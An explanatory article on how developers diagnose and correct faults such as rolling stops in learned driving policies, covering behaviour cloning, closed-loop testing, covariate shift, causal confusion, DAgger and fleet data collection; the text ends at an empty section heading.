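# Correcting undesirable behaviour in learned driving systems

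## What is a learned driving policy, and what can a developer change in it?

A driving policy is the part of an automated driving system that converts sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Engineers used to write driving policies as code. In a learned driving policy, a neural network does some or all of this conversion. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its output resembles recorded human driving or scores well in simulation. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) traces the idea of producing driving commands directly from camera images back to the ALVINN project of 1989. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz both work at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

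Correcting a learned policy differs from ordinary debugging because the unwanted behaviour can't be traced to a specific place in the code. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British developer Wayve, told the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that it is naive to expect to "point to a single line of code" that caused an outcome in a complex intelligent machine. The corrections a developer can make depend on how the system is built.

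### One stop sign, two designs

In a staged driving system, the first component, now usually a neural network, converts camera, radar or laser data into a description of the road users, lanes, obstacles and signs around the car. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call this description the "sensing state". Later components predict what other road users will do, choose a path and a speed, and convert both into steering and braking.

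The open-source driving software Autoware has a stop-sign routine short enough to follow in full. Autoware's *Stop line design* describes how the planner takes the stop line from the map, inserts a stop point in the path, allowing for the vehicle's length, and sets the planned speed to zero from that point on. Autoware's *Stop Line* lists the adjustable parameters, including the margin to leave before the line and how long the car must stay stopped before it moves off. If cars pull away too soon, an engineer can increase the stopping time, and the change applies at every stop line in the map. However, someone has to draw each line in the map by hand, following the steps in Autoware's *Stop line*, and the routine never starts where a line is missing.

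An end-to-end system has no such routine, and no number in it sets how long to wait at the line. Its developers train one network to go from sensor input to planned path, with no hand-written stages in between. The network takes in images of the junction and outputs a path for the next few seconds, which the car follows by steering and braking. The car slows because human drivers slowed in similar training scenes. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI software, wrote in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". A gradient is a calculation of how each parameter should change to reduce an error, so a mistake in the final path can alter every layer of the network, including those that process raw pixels.

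Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, whose company Mobileye sells staged systems, describe a trade-off between the designs. In a staged system, the sensing state may leave out something that matters, and training the later stages cannot recover it. A single network avoids that loss but needs far more data before it handles unfamiliar scenes reliably. The same essay describes a middle way, in which one network outputs both a path and a sensing state. A farm vehicle, for example, appears somewhere in view much more often than it appears directly ahead. A network that must also label objects learns from every sighting, while a network graded only on its path learns from the few occasions when the vehicle affected the driving.

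### What behaviour cloning asks for

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which means training it to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Written out, the objective is

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\log \pi_{\theta}(\tau_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded situations and $i$ indexes them. The scene $s_i$ is the sensor data, usually with the intended route, and $\tau_i$ is the path the human driver then took. The policy $\pi$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\theta}(\tau_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability it gives to the driver's path in that scene. The weight $w_i$ sets how much the example counts, and in the plain version every weight is 1. The logarithm makes the total fall steeply when the policy gives the driver's path a probability near zero. The goal of training is to find $\theta^{*}$, the parameters that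 make the total as large as possible.

One way to give a path a probability is to treat it like a sentence, as Vanhoucke does in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides for Waymo, the American robotaxi company. The "words" are small movements from a fixed vocabulary, and the probability of the path is the product of the probabilities of its movements, each given the ones before. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses a more general form, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$, which is the average, over the data $D$, of a penalty $\ell$ for the gap between the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ and the recorded answer $y$. If the penalty is minus the log-probability, this becomes behaviour cloning.

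Suppose the data contain a hundred near-identical approaches to one stop sign, and the drivers stopped fully in seventy and rolled through in thirty. If the policy gives probability $p$ to stopping, the formula gives a total of $70\log p + 30\log(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.7$. A policy that reaches this maximum and chooses paths in proportion to their probability will roll through three times in ten. Longer training on the same recordings will not reduce that rate, because the policy already has the highest possible total.

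### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test gives the policy a recording of human driving and compares its output with what the driver did, but the output does not affect what the policy sees next. If the policy plans to cross a stop line at walking pace, the test records an error of a metre or two, and the next frame still shows the car at the line, where the human driver stopped. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the policy's output moves the car. The same mistake would put the car past the line, perhaps with traffic coming from the side, and the policy would have to drive on from there.

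Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Researchers differ slightly on what separates open-loop from closed-loop simulation. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a research system, counts a simulation as closed-loop once the car carries out its own actions, even if some of the surrounding vehicles only repeat their recorded movements while others react. Whether those vehicles react can affect a result. If the car stops where the recorded driver did not, a replayed vehicle may hit it from behind because it cannot brake in response.

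Good imitation of recordings does not guarantee good driving. In *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model drove poorly in closed loop in digital reconstructions of scenes whose real recordings it had been trained on, though the rendered images may account for some of the poor driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) offers some support for open-loop scores, because the model whose paths lay furthest from the recorded ones, AD-MLP, also drove worst in closed loop. A single model is weak evidence, however, and *DriveE2E* concludes that closed-loop evaluation remains essential.

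Closed-loop simulation also makes reinforcement learning possible. The policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. *DriveZero* trained a policy from scratch this way, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Its reward was based on serious safety events, arrival at the destination and softer measures of driving quality. With this kind of training, the policy does not need to copy a human path, but somebody has to decide what the reward includes.

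### What counts as undesirable

That decision is hard because driving can be undesirable in three ways: unsafe, unlawful, or merely unlike what passengers and other road users want. The Critic, Waymo's automated evaluator of driving, covers all three, including how comfortable the braking feels. But driving can fail one of these standards and still meet the others. For example, rolling slowly through an empty junction at night is against the law, but it endangers almost nobody and probably suits the passenger.

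One such conflict appears in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier seeking European approval for its driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised). Tesla asks that the car be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep pace with surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the system had exceeded the limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median vehicle around it. This is fair evidence that the car fits in with other drivers, but it cannot settle whether a machine should break a limit because other drivers do.

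Opinions differ on whether imitation resolves such conflicts or just reproduces them. Elluswamy argues that training on human data gives the system human values, for instance in judging when to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz answer that many humans are not good drivers. Both views can be right about different manoeuvres, so a developer has to specify what the car should do at a stop sign before trying to correct what it does there.

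### Where a developer can act

There are five places to intervene:

- The examples: a developer can record or generate new ones, or take bad ones out, as Tesla reportedly did with rolling stops.
- Their weights: raising $w_i$ for full stops makes each of them count for more without any new recording.
- The objective: a developer can add a penalty for crossing the line at speed, or replace imitation with a reward.
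- A check on the output: separate software can inspect each planned path and reject one that crosses the line without a stop.
- The operating domain: the company can restrict the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system drives.

A self-driving system can encounter conditions outside its operating domain. The University of Warwick gives the example of a system that isn't designed for snow but has to work in London, where it occasionally snows. The Warwick team's framework therefore checks whether the training and test data include such conditions.

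### From incident to update

Waymo has published the fullest outline of a release cycle. The cycle begins when the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, or when a rider or local resident complains. Waymo then extracts the relevant data and labels them automatically. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it next generates better behaviour for the same events and uses it as training data. The Critic checks the fix in simulation, and Waymo deploys the retrained policy only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo (2025) has published the criteria for that judgement.

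Waymo trains large "teacher" models and then compresses them into smaller "student" models that can run in the car, so a correction made in the teacher has to carry over to the student. The driver, the simulator and the Critic also all derive from one underlying model. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic the driver would be "grading its own homework". Some of that concern remains even with a Critic, because a blind spot in the shared model could affect both the driving and the Critic's evaluation of it.

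Mobileye diagnoses a failure before retraining its model. In the company's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a tool named Meteor that proposes a cause, for example that the system underrates small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Meteor then searches the company's recordings for similar scenes. If the model does significantly worse on those than on average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and passes the scenes on for training.

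Waiting for failures to happen is slow, however the developer then fixes them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a thousand different failure situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per hour of driving, and a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The fleet then meets about one failure a day. To cut the failure rate tenfold, the developer must fix 900 of the thousand, which they estimate would take around three years even if every fix works and breaks nothing else. But on their own numbers, the nine-hundredth would take more than six years to appear, because failures turn up less often as the fixes accumulate.

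### How much four current systems learn

Wayve makes the strongest public commitment to learning. In a press release about robotaxi pilots planned for Tokyo from late 2026, it describes its AI Driver as end-to-end and independent of high-definition maps (Wayve, 2026). Tesla's dossier likewise places a neural network that imitates good human driving "at the core" of FSD (Supervised), which a human driver must supervise throughout, but that phrase does not specify what else the system contains.

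Waymo also lets training signals run through its whole model, from the planned path back to the sensors. But the model produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts along the way, and the car also uses detailed maps. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based", so part of the check may be learned.

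A system that separates sensing, planning and acting can still contain a learned driving policy, even one that relies little on recordings of human driving. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) assigns these stages to separate models and adds a set of safety rules, RSS, that are not trained. In Mobileye's *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, held in January 2026, the company said that it trains its driving policy by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which simulated road users learn by driving among one another, and that its simulators can produce a billion hours of this practice overnight.

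The companies disagree most sharply about the fixed check. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Kendall says that adding rules to a learned system often gets "the worst of both worlds", or just increases cost and complexity. Each is defending his own company's design, and neither compares one system with and without the check. A developer who needs to correct a rolling stop can use a fixed check on the system's output to block the manoeuvre before any retraining, provided the check recognises the stop line.

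## Why does a learned driving policy do the wrong thing?

A fixed check can stop a car from rolling over a stop line, but the learned policy behind the check still plans to roll. To change that plan, a developer has to know what caused it. The cause may be flaws in the recorded driving, a gap in the recordings, errors that build up as the car drives, a cue that misleads the network, or a conflict between parts of the system. These problems can look identical to a passenger, but a remedy for one may not fix another.

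### The demonstrations contain the fault

Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without coming to a full stop. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of Mobileye slides, call the rolling stop "common & incorrect" and the full stop "rare & correct", and argue that imitation favours the rolling stop. Their other examples are reckless drivers and rude ones who cut in line. The training objective has no term for whether the driver's path was right. The slides don't say how many drivers make rolling stops, but the argument holds wherever most drivers share a bad habit.

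How often an imitation-trained policy repeats a common fault depends on how it chooses a path from the probabilities it has learned. A policy that samples paths in proportion to their probability rolls through stop signs about as often as the drivers it imitates. If most of those drivers rolled through, a policy that always takes the most probable path will do so every time, which is worse than the drivers themselves.

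A policy that outputs a single path without probabilities may average what different drivers did and so do something that none of them did. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained such a policy, TransFuser, on a simulated expert that used only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h). TransFuser's target speeds covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. At a stop sign, the same averaging could turn a mixture of full stops and fast rolls into a slow roll.

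To check whether a policy learned to roll through stop signs from its demonstrations, an engineer can collect recorded approaches to stop signs, count how often the human drivers rolled through, and run the policy on the same scenes. If the policy rolls through about as often as the drivers did, and at the same junctions, the demonstrations are the likely source. Its open-loop error will be low, because it is reproducing the behaviour it was trained to imitate. If the drivers stopped and the policy doesn't, the cause is somewhere else.

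Demonstrations can also mislead when the demonstrator drives well, because the demonstrator may have information that the policy lacks. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The usual demonstrator in CARLA is a program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, including those hidden from the car's sensors. When it brakes for a hidden pedestrian, the policy's training data shows a car braking for no visible reason.

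Nguyen and colleagues made the teacher ignore road users outside the student's camera view and drive more cautiously where the student would be unsure, such as at night or in heavy rain. They retrained the same model on the same amount of data and measured its driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of much shorter routes. The teacher drove no better than before, so the gain came from making its driving easier to copy. A developer can check for this fault by seeing whether the policy's own sensor data shows what the demonstrator reacted to.

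### The situation is missing from the data, or too rare

A policy can also go wrong in scenes where every recorded driver behaved well, if the training data contains too few of them. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) noticed a small example in the CARLA simulator, where their policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data. Hours of recording are a poor measure of coverage. They recorded a hundred hours in a single simulated town, and a policy trained on ten of those hours drove best on most of their tests.

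Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data, rather than ten times as much. Ordinary scenes often have several correct answers, such as merging now or waiting, but a recording shows only one. In their account, even after the network has learned the right probabilities for those scenes, each new recording still pushes its parameters a little towards whichever answer the driver chose. These pushes cancel on average but leave a random jitter that disturbs what the network has learned about rare scenes.

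Let $p$ be the probability that a training example shows the rare situation, $T$ the number of training steps, and $d$ the number of dimensions in the network's input. The useful signal about the rare situation grows as $pT$, while the jitter grows as $\sqrt{T/d}$. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network learns the situation reliably only if this ratio reaches some constant, so $T$ must be at least of order $1/(d\,p^{2})$. Dividing $p$ by ten multiplies the required number of steps by a hundred.

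Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive this for a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer. In their artificial data, nine in ten examples are of one common type and are labelled by coin toss. They conjecture that the large networks in real cars do worse, but they haven't measured one, and their company sells an alternative to pure end-to-end imitation. The calculation also assumes that situations appear in training as often as they occur naturally, which a developer can change. It does explain how a fault can persist even though the recordings contain the right behaviour.

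To test for a gap in the training data, an engineer searches the recordings for scenes like the one that went wrong. Finding almost none strongly suggests a gap. If there are a fair number, the engineer sets some aside from training and compares the policy's error on them with its average error. Mobileye does something similar with its Meteor tool. When there is a gap, the policy's first plan is wrong even if the car is exactly where the human driver's car was.

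### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Some policies do well on every recorded frame and still drive badly. Human drivers keep near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from half a metre to the left. If a small steering error takes the car there, the policy has few relevant training examples, and its next error may be larger. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own driving leads to is called covariate shift.

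Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their bound:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of decisions in a drive, and $J$ is the total expected cost of the drive, where each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is $\pi^{*}$ and the imitator's is $\hat{\pi}$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the imitator chooses differently from the expert, measured only in situations the expert gets into.

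At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has $T = 600$ decisions. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the imitator would make $600 \times 0.001 = 0.6$ mistakes a minute if errors did not compound. The bound allows up to $600^{2} \times 0.001 = 360$ mistakes.

The square comes from multiplying the number of chances to make a first mistake by the number of decisions left to get wrong afterwards, both of which grow with the length of the drive. The figure of 360 is a worst case. Even a policy that never recovered from its first mistake would get about 149 of the 600 decisions wrong on average, because the first mistake often comes late or not at all. But Ross and colleagues cite examples in which the number of wrong decisions grows with the square of $T$, so no general proof can remove the square without further assumptions.

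Cars can usually recover from a mistake, and for that case Ross and colleagues give a second bound, $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate, the total cost of the minute of driving would be at most 3 higher than the expert's. But $\varepsilon$ now has to be the error rate in situations that the imitator gets into, which cannot be measured from recordings of the expert. Their method, DAgger, therefore collects the expert's answers in those situations.

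*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more favourable result for plain behaviour cloning than the 2010 bound. It analyses training on the log-probability of the expert's actions, as in the behaviour-cloning formula given earlier, and shows that, for a given number of recorded drives, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^{2}$. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one set of parameters serves every step, and that the policies training can choose from include the expert's own. Human drivers vary a good deal, as the mixture of stops and rolls at a single sign shows. With an expert whose choices vary, the extra cost still grows no faster than $T$, but the number of recorded drives needed to hold it below a fixed level can grow with $T^{2}$.

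Steering poses a further problem because it is continuous. A policy that picks from a list can match the expert's choice exactly, but a steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the system would settle after a disturbance without any control. In a simulation built to be difficult, their behaviour-cloning policy eventually strayed further than a controller that did nothing.

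The proof covers policies that output one smooth, predictable action at a time. In the same simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions in a row drifted much less. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the problem. How fast errors grow in a particular car therefore depends on how its policy outputs actions and how varied its training data is, so an engineer has to measure it.

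In simulation, recovery is easy to measure by moving the car slightly out of position and seeing whether it comes back. Jaeger and colleagues did this with several CARLA policies that had high scores and no special training in recovery. The policies came back because each received the map coordinates of a "target point" in the centre of the lane, on average every 30 metres, and steered straight at the nearest one when lost. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the coordinates with plain instructions such as "turn right", TransFuser's average route completion fell from 84% to 56%. The target points had kept correcting compounding errors, so the policies scored well in closed-loop tests despite them.

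### The policy relies on a misleading cue

A driving policy that steers straight at the next target point does well on a straight road, but when the point lies beyond a bend, it drives across the opposing lane. Jaeger and colleagues recorded two policies doing this at night. The expert's path in the policies' training data always passed through the target points, so the data didn't distinguish following the road from heading for the point.

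de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem with an imaginary car whose camera can see the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking almost perfectly by watching the light, and will then fail to brake on the road, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. A network with the dashboard covered has to look at the pedestrian instead, and drives better with less information.

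"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" shows that a policy given more information can predict the expert's actions more accurately and still perform worse. The effect appeared in simple control tasks and Atari games when the expert's previous action was added to the input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played. For driving, the paper cites earlier results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V. A policy that could see its own past path had a lower prediction error than one without history (0.834 against 0.989), but it needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had about twice as many collisions. Results varied widely between runs, particularly for collisions, but the direction agrees with the other experiments.

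Codevilla and colleagues found a version of this in CARLA and named it the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a car that is standing still at one moment is nearly always standing still at the next. A policy that receives its own speed as an input can learn that zero speed means no throttle, and the car then stops at a red light and never leaves. Across their tests, the share of drives that failed because the car sat still generally rose with more training data, since every added hour contained more waiting. In a town and weather the policy had not seen, with no traffic, 4% of drives timed out after training on ten hours of data and 42% after training on a hundred. In the new town under familiar weather, however, timeouts fell from about 13% to 8%.

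Those experiments are seven years old and used small networks, but the problem persists. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that strengthening a network's representation of the scene did not remove the target-point habit, which earlier researchers had blamed on poor representation. In clear weather on open roads, their model still swerved towards a target in the next lane and ignored the traffic there. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes causal confusion as a persistent challenge in imitation learning. In robotics more broadly, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of faults "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance carries over to another.

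The most direct recent evidence comes from *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026). Oh and Lee trained five vision-language models, which take in video and answer in text, to watch accident footage and choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. They then erased the object that had caused the accident and asked again. Human viewers changed their decisions far more often when this object was erased than when an irrelevant one was, but most of the models did not. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, changed its answer in 45.7% of cases when the dangerous object was erased, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was, and 45.8% when a random patch of background was. These were small open models that never controlled a car, so we can't assume the result applies to commercial systems.

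Any developer can use the experiment's method to test a suspected cue, by changing only that cue in a familiar scene and checking whether the plan changes. For a car that won't pull away, the cue is the reported speed. The edit also makes the scene slightly unfamiliar, which alone may change the plan, so the developer also needs the control that Oh and Lee used, a similar edit to something that should not matter.

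Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem from covariate shift. De Haan and colleagues hold that reliance on false cues often explains the damage that covariate shift does, while other work attributes the failures to feedback, in which the policy's actions affect its later inputs. The distinction still helps developers diagnose failures. If changing one cue in an otherwise ordinary scene flips the decision, the network is relying on a false cue, whereas a policy that fails only after the car has moved out of position lacks training data from such positions.

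### Aims conflict, or an update to one part changes another

A driving system has several aims, and they can conflict. Tesla was open about the conflict between obeying the speed limit and keeping pace with traffic when it asked to let its cars exceed the limit. Inside a network, a conflict may become visible only after somebody improves how the system handles one of the aims.

Jaeger and colleagues changed the format of TransFuser's output. The original model predicted where the car would be at fixed times, which combines path and speed. The new version predicted a path and separately chose the most likely of a few target speeds. Steering improved, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 0.10 to 0.03 per kilometre, but collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25. The old format had blended the possible speeds, which slowed the car when the model's predictions were uncertain. Nobody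 had designed this effect or known about it. When the researchers averaged the target speeds, weighted by the model's confidence in each, vehicle collisions fell to 0.83.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar result when they weakened the target-point habit. Most kinds of infraction became less frequent, but the car left its route more often, because the habit had also been pulling it back after mistakes. They also found that the target point influenced the older model's steering but not its speed. The two agreed on the planned route because the training data covered only that case. Off the route, the car steered hard toward the target at a speed that did not suit the turn.

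Extra caution can also be a side effect of training. Oh and Lee compared models with and without training in counterfactual reasoning, in which the model explains what would have prevented an accident before choosing an action. With this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in 46% of the accident clips where stopping was right, up from 22%. But it also chose to stop or slow down needlessly in 69% of ordinary clips, up from 25%, which a test on accident clips alone would have missed.

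To find which part of an update caused a fault, engineers run the old and new versions on the same scenes, including scenes unrelated to the update, and then revert one component at a time until the fault disappears. If the system has a fixed check on the policy's output, they also compare the path the policy proposed with the path the car followed. If the proposed path was good and the final path was not, retraining the policy would be wasted effort.

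When a retrained network shows a new fault, the cause may be chance rather than the update. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same settings except for the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One model collided with other vehicles much more often, and the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. Across twelve such training runs, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. A developer therefore needs several training runs both with and without the update before blaming it for a new fault.

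### From symptom to test

One fault can have several causes. A car may roll through stop signs because the drivers it learned from did, and roll through faster when it has drifted out of position. The other tests are therefore still worth running after one finds a cause. Counting how often those drivers showed the same fault is a sensible first test, since it needs only recordings.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Diagnostic test |
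|---|---|---|
| The policy commits the fault about as often as human drivers, and its open-loop error is low | The demonstrations contain the fault | Count the fault among drivers in the same scenes, junction by junction |
| The first plan is already wrong in an unusual scene that drivers handled well | The situation is missing or too rare | Search for similar recordings, hold some out, and compare the error on them with the average |
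| The policy plans well from recorded positions but drives worse as a trip goes on | Small errors lead to unfamiliar states | Move the car slightly out of position in simulation and see whether it recovers |
| An extra input improves open-loop scores and worsens the driving, or a stopped car never restarts | The policy relies on a misleading cue | Change only the suspected cue, then something irrelevant, and compare the effects |
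| A new fault appears after an improvement elsewhere | Aims conflict, or the update changed another part | Run both versions on the same scenes with several random seeds, then revert one component at a time |

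## When does recording more real driving fix the fault?

Recording more real driving can correct a fault caused by a lack of examples. The policy may lack examples of a rare situation, such as a stop sign half hidden by a tree, or of how to recover from a position it reaches only through its own mistakes. Most hours of driving don't help, because they show common situations the policy has already seen, such as one car following another, so the developer has to find the few moments that contain the missing examples.

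### How a fleet finds examples

Cars record far more than they can upload, so part of the search has to happen on board. A trigger is a small program in the car that detects a chosen event and saves the video around it. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent by Karpathy, describes a learned version. As the car's main network processes sensor data, a small classifier computes a score from an intermediate result in that network. The car uses the score to decide whether to transmit the data for training.

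CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) describes how Tesla had its cars detect stop signs, or likely stop signs, and send back a sample of about 10,000 images. Images like these help a network recognise a sign behind a branch, but they don't train it to stop the car.

By 2021, Tesla's fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Tesla also ran networks in "shadow mode", which the chipmaker NVIDIA describes as having a network make predictions without controlling the car while the system logs its mistakes. The resulting dataset held about a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours. Teslarati reported that Elluswamy put the fleet's driving in 2025 at 500 years a day. At that rate the fleet drives 2,800 hours in under a minute, so nearly all of the work is choosing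 what to keep.

A trigger finds only the cases somebody thought to look for, and only after it reaches the cars. Engineers can search stored recordings without waiting for a trigger to be installed. *Technically Speaking*, from the robotaxi developer Motional, gives the example of a pedestrian almost hidden behind an object. Engineers write a query for similar cases, run it over the company's drive logs, and can leave it running on each new drive. People label the scenes where the car failed to detect the pedestrian, while a more accurate system in the data centre can automatically label those where the car detected the pedestrian but predicted the wrong movement.

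Some search tools accept a sentence or a sample clip instead of a query. A model converts the request and every clip into lists of numbers, and the search returns the clips whose numbers are closest to the request's. Mobileye's Meteor tool looks for scenes that match a suspected cause, and the company receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles.

When an event is too rare or too dangerous to wait for, a developer can stage it on closed ground, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin, Texas. Staging produces many examples in a day, at distances and angles the engineers choose.

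### The arithmetic of rarity

In October 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples of a situation that arises once every 50,000 miles takes 50 million miles of driving, or 25 weeks. If the recording trigger catches only half the cases, it takes 50 weeks. If the situation arises only once in a million miles, it takes 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, even with a trigger that catches every case.

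False alarms add to the work. A trigger that fires wrongly once every 1,000 miles would produce 50,000 useless clips over those 50 million miles, and a person or program would have to sort through about fifty of them for each good one.

A larger fleet shortens the wait. If Tesla's fleet averaged 30 miles an hour over its 500 years of driving a day, it would cover 50 million miles in about nine hours. When a person is driving, the recording also shows what the driver did, which the system can learn to copy, whether it was good or bad. A driverless car's log shows the situation and what the policy did in it. In the incident that prompted the notice, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove around a stopped school bus, so the log contains only a bad example, and the developer has to get the right behaviour from somewhere else.

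### DAgger: collecting the policy's own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the recoveries that recordings of human driving lack by letting the policy go wrong. In its simplest form, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed works like this:

1. An expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy drives, and the developer records the situations it reaches.
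3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds the labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert's labels train the policy to steer back after a small error, so the error is less likely to compound. Training on all the data collected so far, not just the latest round, keeps the policy from losing what it learned earlier.

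The earlier bound for a recoverable mistake, $uT\varepsilon$, needed the policy's error rate in the situations it gets into itself. DAgger trains on those situations, which leads to the guarantee

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the length of the drive. If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, so that $u$ stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which deep networks don't have. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to a modern driving policy, though it is still a reason to try the method.

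Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, on a track floating in space, where a kart can fall off. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because nearly all of them looked alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained on its play often got stuck against one. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck, but the expert labelled those situations, and the policies learned to get free.

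### Takeovers in place of live labels

Labelling is awkward in a real car because, as *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out, people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. If the policy is driving and the expert's wheel has no effect, the expert gets no such feedback. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the expert and the policy at random from moment to moment, which feels to the expert like a delay in the steering and can lead to overcorrection. It is also risky to let a half-trained policy drive a real car.

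In the alternative proposed by Kelly and colleagues, the policy drives until a person judges the situation unsafe, then the person takes over and keeps full control until the car is safe again. Only these recoveries go into the dataset. They tested this in a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. Over 5,000 samples, the behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the takeover-trained policy did neither. They caution that so few events are weak statistical evidence, but the takeover-trained policy also did better in their simulations.

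Any fleet with human supervisors produces takeovers every day, but not every takeover indicates a fault. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyses 6,206 of the 16,446 takeovers collected from 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. It excludes unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or make a stop that the system could not handle. The excluded cases include stops at stop signs, so a developer working on rolling stops would need a different filter.

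Takeovers also come late. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average. A policy that copies the recording learns an emergency response. Easing off a few seconds earlier would probably have been better, but the log does not contain that action because the system was still driving.

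### An early warning about adding everything

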